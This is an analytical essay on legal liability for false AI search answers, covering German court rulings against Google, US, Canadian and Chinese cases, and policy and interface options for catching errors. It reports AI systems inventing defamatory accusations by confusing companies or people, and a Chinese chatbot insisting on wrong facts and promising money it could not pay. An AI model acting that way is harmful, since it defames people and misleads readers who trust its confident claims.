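The Munich case concerned a publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the name of the publishing house's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On 20 January 2026, the overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, demands for payment from customers who had already paid, and a firm that kept changing its name to be harder to identify. It advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely cautious.

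Six days later the same search produced a different overview, which said the shop sent bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many customers couldn't remember. LG München I (2026), the official text of the judgment, reproduces both overviews. Each cited a law firm's warning about another company, and the warning didn't mention the publishers. Google's model had apparently treated several businesses as one, perhaps because two of the names were alike.

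Three weeks after the publishers complained, Google had only asked for more information. By the hearing on 23 April, the text had changed. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning and argued that it had therefore met its duty to check. It didn't claim that anyone had looked into the complaint and found it justified.

### Why the Munich court held Google responsible

German law distinguishes between someone who violates another person's rights directly and someone who only contributes to a violation by a third party. A search engine that links to a libel is a contributor, so it has to act only when a specific complaint reveals an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated Google as a direct violator, for the reasons given in LG München I, paragraphs 33 to 46.

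The judges first considered the form of the answer. The overview said "Yes" to the user's query, summarised the accusations, listed the features of the supposed scam and recommended what to do. None of the linked pages had this arrangement. The judges attributed the result to Google because it had introduced the AI model and offered it to users, and because only Google could influence the algorithms.

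They gave more weight to the content. No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious firms or reported that they kept changing their names, so Google could not have been passing on a third party's statement.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had excused search engines from checking links partly because they have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges thought an AI overview was different, since Google can compare its own text with the pages it used. In this case, an automated comparison would probably have caught the error, because the cited article was about somebody else.

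The BGH had held that people need search engines to find their way around the web, but the judges did not accept that people also need overviews for this. The source list already helps people find their way, and an overview is convenient but not necessary. Google had argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence for this.

Google's remaining defence was that readers can follow the links and know better than to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but held Google liable anyway. They compared the overview to a headline on the front page of a newspaper. German courts hold a publisher responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement, even when the article inside corrects the impression, because many people read only the front page. The overview was also complete in itself, and in the judges' view it gave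 readers no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that if everyone had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the benefit Google claimed for it.

Google could respond to the remark about hints by putting a more prominent warning in the overview. But that would probably not be enough, because the judges' main point was that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the listener could have found out the truth.

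Their last reason was that a rule limited to obvious violations would leave a gap in protection, because the victim of an accusation the AI invented has no page author to sue.

The ruling treats the overview as Google's own statement but leaves open whether Google must check it before anyone complains. The court did not need to decide that question because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form.

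### An interim ruling

The judgment is an interim injunction, a quick order that stops a harm until a full trial or a settlement. The parties only had to make their facts credible, for example with a sworn statement, rather than prove them in the usual way. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported it in June. Other regional courts are free to rule differently.

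An injunction also applies only to future statements. It doesn't depend on whether Google was at fault, and it doesn't compensate the publishers for customers they lost in January. If Google repeats the banned statements, a court can fine it up to €250,000 each time. The fines don't cover the overviews that led to the lawsuit, so those cost Google only legal fees. It has to pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' lawyers' fees, and the publishers bear the rest.

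Google argued that no injunction was necessary because the false text had disappeared. The judges disagreed because Google hadn't signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for a repeat, and Google itself said nobody could be certain that the algorithms wouldn't produce the statements again. A newspaper can stop printing an article it regrets, but an overview changes by itself, so a correction may last only until the next change. The publishers therefore had good reason to want a binding order.

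### Who had to prove what

Treating the overview as Google's own statement changed when Google had to act and affected who had to prove whether the accusations were true. The judges went through the accusations one at a time.

Some of the statements were factual claims that would damage any business, such as that the publishers ignored letters or went on charging people who had paid. Google had to show that these claims were true, under a principle the judges took from the criminal law on defamation. Google pointed to bad reviews on consumer websites. The judges said that reviews by unknown users don't establish that something happened, and that Google hadn't shown that it or its AI model had tested the claims.

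The accusations about scams and subscription traps were partly opinion, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But an opinion loses much of this protection if it rests on false facts. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the dubious firms, and Google offered nothing specific to rebut it.

The judges also gave Google less protection under freedom of expression than a human critic would have received. They reasoned that an algorithm had generated the opinion, so it didn't express anyone's conviction, and that offering AI search was mainly a business activity. This is compatible with treating the text as Google's own when it causes harm, because a company can be responsible for what its machine produces without having a view of its own to express.

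The publishers lost on two points. The first was the overview's claim linking them to a debt-collection company. The judges held that working with debt collectors doesn't damage a firm's reputation enough to reverse the burden of proof, so the publishers had to show that the claim was false, and their sworn statement didn't mention it. The second was a statement about selling subscriptions in a dubious way, which the publishers wanted banned but the judges couldn't find in either overview. It does seem to appear in the last sentence of the first overview, as reproduced in the official text.

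Reversing the burden of proof helps a victim considerably. Suppose an AI overview contains the claim that a small firm never answers its customers' letters. If the firm has to prove the opposite, it must search its files for letters and replies, and even many replies wouldn't show that it had answered every letter. If Google has to prove the claim, it must find customers who wrote and got no answer. Under the data-protection ruling *TU and RE v Google*, by contrast, a person who wants a link removed has to show that the page is manifestly inaccurate.

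The burden on Google is heavy when the overview accurately repeats a page. If a reviewer wrote that nobody answered the phone, an automated check against the page would find support for the claim and let it through, but the Munich judges would still expect Google to show that the claim was true. A company can comply only by leaving out damaging claims that rest on anonymous reviews. That would protect many businesses from false accusations, but it would also hide true complaints about some bad businesses.

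### The same result for AI Mode

A court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode in an interim order of 24 September 2026. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the applicant was a professor who had been a senior doctor at a university hospital until June. On 28 August a colleague told him what AI Mode answered to a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. The answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor.

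He wrote to Google the same day to explain the mix-up, but Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September achieved nothing, and new searches brought up similar texts. The court then banned three versions of the answer. It accepted the doctor's sworn statement, and the judges also happened to know that the criminal case had been against somebody else.

They held that Google could easily have checked the complaint, and that putting the doctor's objections to its own AI would have revealed that the statements were false. This is a little optimistic, since language models sometimes repeat their mistakes when challenged, as ChatGPT did when Frederick Riehl questioned its story about Mark Walters. But the method takes almost no effort, and a complaint that two named people were confused gives the model something definite to look up.

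The doctor got his order in less than four weeks. The case also shows the limits of what German courts have decided so far. Google had known about the error and refused to correct it, so it would probably have lost even under a rule that makes companies liable only after notice, provided the court had considered the violation obvious.

### The Berlin ruling

The company that sued Google in Berlin distributes branded perfumes. When users asked Google for "Duftzwillinge", cheaper perfumes that smell like well-known ones, the overviews and AI Mode listed imitations of the company's brands and linked to the shops that sold them. For some searches, Google also showed ads for imitations above the overview. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to promote copies. The court rejected the application on 1 June 2026 (LG Berlin II, 2026).

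EU trademark law gives the owner of a mark a claim only against someone who uses it. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets "use" narrowly, requiring the user to control how the sign appears and employ it in its own commercial communication. The court ruled in 2010 that Google doesn't use a trademark when it lets advertisers buy the name as a search keyword, even though it earns money from the sale. A marketplace such as Amazon, however, may be using a mark when it presents other sellers' goods in a way that makes customers think the goods are the marketplace's own.

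The Berlin judges concluded that nobody would think Google sold perfume. They held that the many links and preview images, and the overview's position above the ordinary results, would show a reasonably attentive user that Google had only created "a new search result format", even if the text didn't expressly refer to its sources. They also found that Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what other people had published and which of it matched the query.

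The competition claim failed for a different reason: a perfume distributor and a search engine aren't competitors. Google wasn't paid for the links in the AI texts, and the distributor hadn't shown that the texts favoured Google's advertisers.

The weakest part of the ruling is the judges' claim that Google has no influence on the text. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters, and decides how answers are structured and displayed. Google may have no preference for one imitation perfume over another, but that doesn't show it has no influence on the text.

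### How much the rulings conflict

Much of the difference comes from the field of law. A defamation claim depends on whether Google made a statement, while a trademark claim depends on whether it used a sign to promote its business. A magazine that writes that a cheap perfume smells like an expensive one, for example, is making its own statement but isn't selling perfume under either name. Similarly, the Berlin judges could have called the overview Google's own statement and still rejected the trademark claim.

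The facts also differ. The Munich overviews contained accusations that no linked page had made, whereas the Berlin ones seem to have reported fairly accurately what the shops offered. A defamation claim over the Berlin perfume list would have failed even if the Munich judges had treated the list as Google's own words, since German law generally allows true statements of fact. The Berlin judges might have decided differently about an invented accusation. They argued that third-party pages determined the content, which would have been hard to argue about a connection between companies that no page mentioned.

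SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from a German law firm, concludes that the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other, and that a provider's risk rises as its answers move further from their sources. That is sensible advice for a company, but it oversimplifies the law. The Munich judges also banned statements that may have come from customer reviews, holding that Google had made those claims its own by rewriting them in words the reviews didn't contain. On that reasoning, even a faithful paraphrase can be Google's own statement, and nearly every sentence of an AI overview is a paraphrase.

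The courts also disagree about how readers understand the overviews. The Berlin judges thought the links show users that they are looking at a summary of other people's pages, while the Munich judges thought the overview presents a finished answer even with the links. Neither court cited research on what users think.

In the available studies, readers seldom open the links, and even invented references reassure them. This supports the Munich judges, who thought readers usually have no occasion to check. It doesn't refute the Berlin judges, because a reader can know that Google has summarised other people's pages and still not open them. To decide between the courts on this point, someone would have to ask readers whose statement they think the answer is.

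The Berlin judges didn't rule on what Google must do after a complaint, because the perfume company had told them its case wasn't about whether Google had failed to act after learning of a violation. The Munich judges didn't decide what Google must do before it receives a complaint.

Antitrust law may give companies a third way to challenge a false AI text. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the regional court in Frankfurt considers that such a text can, under certain conditions, impede competition.

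### The United States

In the United States, whether an AI answer is the company's own statement matters under Section 230, which doesn't protect a service from liability for unlawful content it helped to create. In O'Kroley's case, changing the spacing and fonts of a search extract didn't count as helping to create it. A model that writes new sentences contributes more, but courts still have to decide how much a service must contribute to lose protection. The Walters ruling doesn't answer that question, because Judge Cason decided the case on other grounds.

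Courts might treat an AI answer as the company's own statement in two cases against Google. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware in 2025 over false statements by Google's AI models that connected him with sexual assault and, he says, cited sources that didn't exist. On 24 July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. At that stage an American judge decides only whether the plaintiff would have a claim if his allegations were true, so Starbuck can now seek evidence, but the ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable.

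Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google after customers cancelled their contracts. The customers had read in Google's results that the state's attorney general had taken legal action against the company over deceptive sales practices. According to Wolf River, the attorney general had never sued it.

Section 230 protects companies that pass on other people's information, which a company isn't doing if its chatbot invents both an accusation and its source. An overview such as the one about Wolf River is closer to the Munich case, because real pages existed and the argument would be about whether Google's model added the false connection. The hardest case would be an overview that accurately paraphrases a libel from someone's website. The purpose of Section 230 suggests protecting it, since the false claim came from the website, but the wording would still be Google's.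 American courts may therefore distinguish between invented and sourced claims, which the Munich judges didn't do.

Losing Section 230 wouldn't make Google liable for every false answer, because American defamation law also requires fault. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and a private person usually has to prove at least carelessness. It is hard to show that a company knew about one sentence among billions unless somebody had told it, so a complaint to the company is important evidence for public figures such as Starbuck. In practice, the fault requirement brings back something like the notice rule.

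The remedies also differ. American courts rarely order anyone to stop making a statement before a trial, because they see such orders as a threat to free speech. A successful American plaintiff may receive a large sum after several years, while the Aachen doctor got the false text banned within four weeks but received no compensation.

### Canada

In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading in a Google AI overview that he was a sex offender. Google's system had confused him with another man. The First Nation later apologised to him.

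His lawsuit in Ontario could be easier to win than an American one. In Canadian common law, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant published defamatory words about him, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The words are presumed false unless the defendant proves them true. Much therefore depends on whether Google published the overview. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that someone who merely links to a libel doesn't publish it, but an overview that states the accusation on the results page is much harder to describe as a mere link. Google may still argue that it distributed the words unknowingly, though that defence would be weaker for an author than for a bookseller.

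MacIsaac's loss was also unusually easy to trace, because the organisers told him why they had cancelled. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of an AI answer usually doesn't tell the applicant the reason.

### A reader's claim in Hangzhou

In all these cases, somebody complained about what an answer said about them or their products. A reader named Liang brought a different kind of case to the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court that specialises in online disputes. He had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot's replies repeated that the information was correct, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he take the matter to the Hangzhou court. The chatbot acknowledged the error only after he showed it the university's official information. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan and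 lost.

The judges first held that the promise didn't bind the company, because an AI model isn't a legal person and can't make a binding declaration, and the company hadn't authorised it to make one on its behalf. This is nearly the opposite of the Canadian tribunal's decision about Air Canada's chatbot. But Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its fares, while nobody would expect a general chatbot to have the authority to give away its owner's money.

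The judges then treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the company would be liable only if it was at fault. They required companies to block content the law prohibits, but thought current technology can't guarantee the accuracy of ordinary answers. For those, a company has to take reasonable precautions and warn users clearly. The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval from outside sources to make its answers more reliable, and Liang hadn't shown that the mistake caused him any loss.

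So the answer could be the company's output without the company having to stand behind it. The judges also thought that too strict a duty would hold back a new technology. Their result fits the view that readers should check answers, since Liang's question was about a university campus and he could have looked it up on an official website. It would be harder to accept if a patient had taken a wrong dose. The court's distinction between prohibited and inaccurate content doesn't seem to reflect how much harm an inaccuracy can do.

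### Finding, proving and correcting

| Case | Who noticed the error | Who has to prove what | What happened to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | The publishers | Google had to show that damaging factual claims were true | It changed before the hearing, and the court banned a repeat |
| Aachen | A colleague of the doctor | The doctor gave a sworn statement that the claims were false | The court banned it after Google had refused twice to act |
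| Starbuck | Starbuck | He must show that the claims are false and that Google knew or was reckless | The lawsuit seeks damages |
| Wolf River | Customers who cancelled | The company must show that the claim is false and probably that Google was careless | The lawsuit seeks damages |
| MacIsaac | The concert's organisers | Google must prove truth if the court finds that it published the claim | The court has yet to rule on Google's responsibility |
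| Hangzhou | The user | He had to show fault and a loss, and failed | The chatbot gave way when he produced the official information |

The company behind the answer did not find the error in any of these cases. Courts that treat the answer as the company's own statement can shift the work of proving and correcting to the company, but someone else still has to notice the error.

Damages will probably do more than injunctions to make companies look for errors themselves. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million answers contain a false statement that costs somebody $5,000. If one victim in ten complains and Google only has to correct the text, handling the 100 complaints costs it $3,000 at $30 each, plus legal fees for the few that reach a court. Comparing all the answers with their sources by machine would cost $6,000 to $64,000, so it might not be worth doing.

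If Google also had to pay the 100 victims for their losses, it would owe them $500,000. A comparison that caught only half of the errors would save Google about $250,000, several times what the comparison costs even at the higher price. The comparison would also prevent the errors affecting 450 of the 900 victims who never complained.

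## Design and policy options compared

The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to look for errors before anyone complains. A company can also make errors easier for readers to find without a court ruling or new law. Such design changes mostly make checking easier but leave it to the reader, while policy changes mostly shift the burden of errors and their correction to the company.

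### A link for each claim

If an answer has eight links at the end, the reader has to guess which link goes with which claim. Putting a link after each claim removes the guessing. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a user's own documents, do this. The company pays slightly more to produce the answer and the reader finds the right page sooner, but she still has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim.

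Many chatbot replies give readers no link to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) covers 368,644 replies from real conversations. Of these, 31.9% attributed something to a source in words, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records may lack some links that users saw.

Working links help some people reject wrong answers, though not many. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from prepared AI answers, some of them wrong. When a wrong answer came without links, 21.8% of responses were correct. With three links to real, relevant pages, 31.8% were correct, and people spent about half a minute longer on the question. Participants clicked a link on 22% to 28% of the answers that had links. But adding a paragraph of reasoning, which AI overviews usually include along with links,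 removed most of the gain. Only 23.1% of responses were correct when a wrong answer had both.

Making links more prominent doesn't get more people to open them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people use a chatbot to research a controversial topic and write a short essay. Source cards at the foot of the answer or in a sidebar got about 25 mouse hovers per person, against four or five for a collapsed list or a pop-up card. Some of those hovers were probably accidental, because the cards were larger. Clicks averaged less than one per person in every design and were lowest, at 0.32, with the pop-up card, perhaps because people found its extract sufficient. People who saw the sidebar also moved further towards agreeing with the claims about their topic. Ouyang and Narechania examined 1,517 references in nine AI systems and concluded that references are often decorative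 in current designs.

### The supporting words beside each claim

A company could go further and print the sentence from the source next to the claim. Readers then don't have to search the page for it, and the company pays to find it only once per answer, however many people read the answer. Ma similarly proposes that scientists publish a map of their claims and evidence alongside each paper, so that each reader doesn't have to reconstruct it.

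In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much time this saves. They asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals, and made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an explanation by a second AI model. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published averages and the 30% error rate.

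| Help given | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 41% | about 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, but people with the AI explanation missed significantly more errors. The researchers had told them that a second AI would check the answer, but prompted that AI to justify the answer. A company that asks its own model to explain why an answer is right would be doing much the same.

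The paragraphs saved 13 seconds, worth about 6 cents at the 30 cents a minute used earlier. They should save more on the open web, because readers wouldn't have to find the page either. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that readers also doubted some correct answers. If only one answer in ten were wrong and these rates held, people with the paragraphs would catch 81 errors in 1,000 answers but doubt 143 correct ones. That may be acceptable if a doubtful reader just keeps looking, but not if she gives up on a correct drug dose.

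Short extracts also suit some answers better than others. When an answer drew on several parts of the article, the group given paragraphs seemed to do worse than the group given the whole text, though the difference could be chance. Google shows overviews mostly for "how" and "why" questions, which often have answers of this kind. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people read fewer sentences and judged more accurately when the most useful evidence came first. Highlighting the relevant facts also sped up checking in *HoT* (2025), a test with 63 students.

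A model that must quote its sources still has to choose the right words to quote. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, requiring an exact quote for every claim. The best models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98% of its claims, but only 37.1% had quotes that supported every detail. A claim might specify a drug, a dose and an age group, for example, while the quote covers only the drug and the dose. A second search of the same guideline sections for better quotes raised the figure for Opus to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore usually contained the evidence, and a company could show it to readers by paying for a second search.

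A simple program can rule out invented quotes by confirming that each quote appears on the page, but it can't check whether the page is right. For example, the advice to eat rocks would pass because the article from The Onion contains a matching quote.

Too much evidence can also make a tool harder to use. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers at NASA edited AI-written drafts, once with ordinary citations and once with a tool that matched every claim to evidence and flagged the gaps. They trusted the AI less with the tool (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22), but they kept just as much of its text and found the tool harder to use. They were unpaid volunteers with about 20 minutes per task, so some may have noticed problems they didn't have time to fix.

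A simpler display did better in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026). Its chatbot made claims about data, and each citation opened a small window with the steps and results behind the claim. People given these citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect ones as less accurate, than people given no explanation.

### Marking the doubtful parts

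In the SUV experiment, red highlighting on doubtful numbers at least doubled the share of people who got the difficult choice right. The highlighting leaves the reader less to check, and the developer and the platform share its cost.

Li and Aral found a less useful effect when they added highlighting to Google's overviews. Each participant saw some answers with only the text the model was unsure of marked, in orange, and others with confident text also marked, in green. Both versions lowered trust in the answer, so adding green didn't cancel the effect of the orange. People with highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results than people who saw the same text without it. They seem to have discounted the answer without checking it. The difference may be because the SUV participants had to choose a car and could ask again in the same box, whereas these people only had to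 rate a text.

Confidence marks may work better when they come with an explanation and a suggested next step. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared plain confidence marks with a system that ranks the doubtful passages, explains the problem with each and suggests what to do next. The 18 participants checked more efficiently with the fuller system and found the work less demanding. The study was small and tested the researchers' own design.

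Either kind of mark is only as reliable as the model's uncertainty estimates, which were little better than chance in Ahuja's tests on long summaries.

### A prompt to check first

A notice such as "Check this dose with a pharmacist before you take it" costs the company almost nothing, but the reader still has to do the checking and bears any harm from skipping it.

In *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues studied 45 people's everyday use of ChatGPT or Claude for two weeks, with a browser extension in which a second AI model reviewed every reply. The extension only recorded problems in the first week, then displayed warnings about them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said they were more aware of possible harms. But they challenged the chatbot, asked for a source or checked a fact after 10.8% of flagged replies when warnings were shown, compared with 8.7% when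 they were hidden, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. These figures exclude any checking outside the chat.

The extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, which is probably too many for users to take each flag seriously. Users found warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters more helpful than average (80% against 67%), which supports prompting only when the stakes are high. However, some users trusted a reply more when the extension reported no issues, which meant only that the second model hadn't noticed any.

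More elaborate prompts haven't done much better. In *Can You Tell Me?*, one group used a chat assistant that coached them in comparing sources instead of answering the health question. It didn't significantly improve their answers or get them to open more pages, largely because they spent the time chatting. In *MetaCues* (2026), some of the 146 participants got prompts to reflect while they searched with AI. Their queries were somewhat more varied on one topic, and they became more confident in their opinions, but that doesn't show they were better informed. A few participants in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) stopped searching early despite similar prompts.

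Prompting readers to check an answer may benefit the company more than the readers. OpenAI's warnings counted in its favour in the Walters case, and a specific prompt would be better evidence than a general disclaimer.

### No written answer

The company can also prevent errors by showing only the source list when it can't match an answer to its sources. Xu and colleagues found an unsupported claim in 58% of overviews, so applying this rule strictly would remove more than half of them. Deleting only the unmatched sentences would do less damage if the matching is accurate.

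*Beyond fabrication* (2026) shows how much verification depends on the matching program. It examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents. People had traced some of these numbers to the underlying results. A strict program certified only about half of the traceable claims, while an AI model recognised 97% of them. But about one in nine of the claims that the AI model accepted wasn't traceable. Of the claims that both accepted, 51 out of 52 were traceable. A company could show the claims that both accept and have the AI model sort the rest, though it would lose some true sentences.

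Another version shows no answer for certain subjects, such as named private individuals, small companies or health. Each reader then loses time worth about 54 cents, if the SUV experiment is a guide. If one answer in a thousand about small companies is false and costs the company $5,000, the expected harm is $5 per answer. Withholding an answer is then worthwhile unless ten or more people would have read it, though more readers would probably also mean more harm. For a famous company with thousands of readers and a press office, showing the answer could be the better choice.

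A rule of this kind has to cover answers as well as questions, because someone who asks which magazine publishers run subscription traps hasn't named a company, but the reply might. The rule would also hide accurate warnings about companies that do cheat their customers. On health questions, the source list may lead a reader to worse advice than the overview would have given.

### Correction by a deadline

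Under a correction rule, the company would have to examine a complaint within, say, seven days and remove a false claim from its answers however the question is worded. This moves the work of correction to the company and limits the harm, but the person described still has to find the error.

Because answers vary, a company can't tell from one search whether a correction has worked. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same shopping questions to Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's SearchGPT daily for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited sources kept changing although the pages hardly did. Sielinski works for a company that measures how visible websites are in AI answers. If a false claim appears in one answer in five, a single search will miss it 80% of the time, and it takes 14 searches to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

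The company cannot test every possible wording, but it could keep a list of claims it has rejected and check each new answer that names the complainant against that list. At the prices given earlier, each check would cost a few cents at most. The main danger is false complaints from businesses that want to hide true criticism. Requiring a sworn statement, like those the Munich publishers and the Aachen doctor gave, would make lying riskier.

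Notice-based liability makes the deadline enforceable, because a company that ignores a justified complaint has to pay. The BGH limits this liability to obvious violations, which would let companies refuse most complaints that need any investigation, so the rule for AI answers should drop that limit. Grünecker thinks the Munich court's remarks on the duty to act on complaints may matter more to search companies in the end than its finding that the overview was Google's own statement.

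### Liability for own statements

If the law treats an AI answer as the company's own statement and awards damages, the company bears the cost of errors even before anyone has complained. This rule mainly protects the people and businesses that answers describe, and does little for a reader who misses a train because of a wrong answer.

The company might leave out true complaints along with false ones, and one large claim could close a small answer engine. A cap on damages would keep small services in business, but the people they harm would bear any losses above the cap.

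### Protection for audited services

Lawmakers could instead protect a company from damages if independent auditors find that the pages it cites support a high enough share of its claims, for example 95%. The company would then pay for preventing errors and for the audit, and third parties would bear the harm from the errors that remain.

The audit itself could be cheap. To measure a rate near 95% to within one percentage point, an auditor needs a random sample of about 1,800 claims, or more if claims from the same answer tend to fail together. At 60 cents for each two-minute human check, 1,800 checks would cost about $1,100.

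Agreeing on what counts as support is harder. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, used two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims. One classed 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. A service required to keep unsupported claims under 15% would pass or fail depending on which checker the auditor used. Both checkers found the most unsupported claims in finance, so audits may be better at ranking services or subjects than at measuring against a fixed threshold.

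A company could also pass by copying its sources faithfully, mistakes included. At 95% support, a million overviews with 13 claims each would contain 650,000 unsupported claims. Most would be harmless, but a high average doesn't help someone falsely described as a criminal. Lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by withholding the protection in cases about named people and small businesses, or by keeping the duty to correct.

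### Stored copies

If companies had to keep every answer with its date and links, an injured person could demand the record instead of relying on printouts. This would move the work of documenting the answer from the injured person to the company.

Storage wouldn't be expensive. If an overview and its links take up five kilobytes, the roughly 700 billion overviews that Google shows in a year would fill 3.5 million gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's answers would cost $70,000 a month, although making the archive searchable would cost more.

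A searchable archive could also help people find errors about themselves, which no liability rule does. Anyone who proved their identity could ask for all the answers that mention them. The rejected tenant could discover the false conviction without knowing which landlord had asked about him. But the archive would contain sensitive information, so the company would have to separate the answers from the identity of whoever asked. People who share a name would sometimes receive each other's records, and a data breach could expose every rumour in the archive.

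### Licence fees or a levy

Fees and levies move part of the cost of establishing facts from publishers and fact-checkers to answer-engine companies. They don't change who checks the answers, so they work better alongside another rule than in place of one. A levy could pay extra to publishers who supply their evidence in a form that machines can easily compare with an answer, similar to Ma's maps of claims. This would give publishers a reason to make answers easier for the engines to check. Someone would have to check that the evidence was real, or the fund would reward pages that only look well documented.

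### The EU's transparency code

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in 2026, asks for much less. It accompanies Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

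Such a mark shows where a text came from, not whether it's true, and the heading of an AI Overview already shows its origin. The exception is more interesting because it gives publishers a small reward for checking a text and taking responsibility for it.

Grünecker describes the code as focused on transparency, documentation and risk management. The firm reads it as support for the Berlin court's view because the code doesn't treat a provider as the author of everything its model writes. That is weak support, since a code about labelling need not cover liability for false statements. Grünecker also once calls it the "GPAI Code", which is the name of a separate code on documentation and risk management for developers of general-purpose models.

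### Who gains and who pays

| Option | Reader | Model developer | Deploying platform | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link for each claim | Finds the page faster but still compares | Little change | Pays slightly more per answer | Publishers may get a few more visits |
| Quote beside each claim | Checks faster but may doubt correct answers | Has to train models to quote enough | Pays for a second search | Publishers may lose visits |
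| Marked uncertainty | Knows where to look, if the marks are right | Supplies confidence figures | Displays them | Little change |
| Prompt to check | Does all the checking | No change | Pays almost nothing | Little change |
| No written answer | Spends a minute or two on the source list | No change | Loses income from the answer | People described are safer, and publishers get visits |
| Correction by a deadline | Later readers benefit | Helps if the model causes the error | Pays for repair | Has to find the error and complain |
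| Notice-based liability | Gains little directly | May share costs by contract | Pays if it fails to act | Bears the loss until the deadline |
| Liability for own statements | Gets fewer false and fewer critical answers | May share costs by contract | Pays for harm to those described | Recovers what it can prove |
| Protection for audited services | Sees fewer unsupported claims | Has a reason to improve the model | Pays for the audit but not for damages | Bears the remaining harm |
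| Stored copies | Gives up some privacy | No change | Pays for the archive | Can prove what appeared |
| Licence fees or levy | May pay through higher prices | Pays if the law includes it | Pays | Publishers and fact-checkers get money |

### One false answer under three rules

Suppose ten people a day search for the name of a roofing firm with eight employees, and half of them see an AI overview that attributes to it a fraud case against a firm with a similar name. If one in ten of those readers hires somebody else as a result, and each lost job costs the firm $400 in profit, the firm loses an average of $200 a day. It learns of the error on day 40, when a customer mentions the overview and the loss has reached $8,000. The firm complains at once, and the search company corrects the text seven days later, by which time the loss is $9,400.

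Under notice-based liability, the company spends $30 investigating the complaint and owes nothing, because it met the deadline. The roofer bears the whole $9,400. If the company fixes only the exact search in the complaint, and a quarter of people word their searches differently, the roofer keeps losing $50 a day until it complains again.

If the overview counts as the company's own statement and the firm can claim damages, the company has a reason to check the text against its sources before showing it. Suppose the check catches nine in ten errors of this kind, because the cited page is about somebody else. In the tenth case, the firm loses $9,400 and sues. It has lost about 23 customers but can trace only six, so it recovers $2,400 before legal fees.

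Under audited protection, the company makes the same comparison to pass the audit, and the correction deadline still applies. When an error gets through, the firm recovers nothing.

| | Notice-based liability | Liability for own statements | Protection for audited services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the false text appears | Certain | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Firm's loss if it appears | $9,400 | $9,400 | $9,400 |
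| Damages | $0 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Firm's average loss | $9,400 | $700 | $940 |

Most of the improvement comes from the comparison rather than the damages. The two rules that lead the company to compare differ by only $240 on average, but by $2,400 for the firm whose error gets through.

Stored copies would change the result under all three. The firm could show that the false text had appeared 235 times, which would give a judge a basis for estimating the number of customers it can't name. If it also searched the archive for its own name once a month, it would find a new error after about 15 days on average instead of 40. Even under notice-based liability, its loss would fall from $9,400 to about $4,400.
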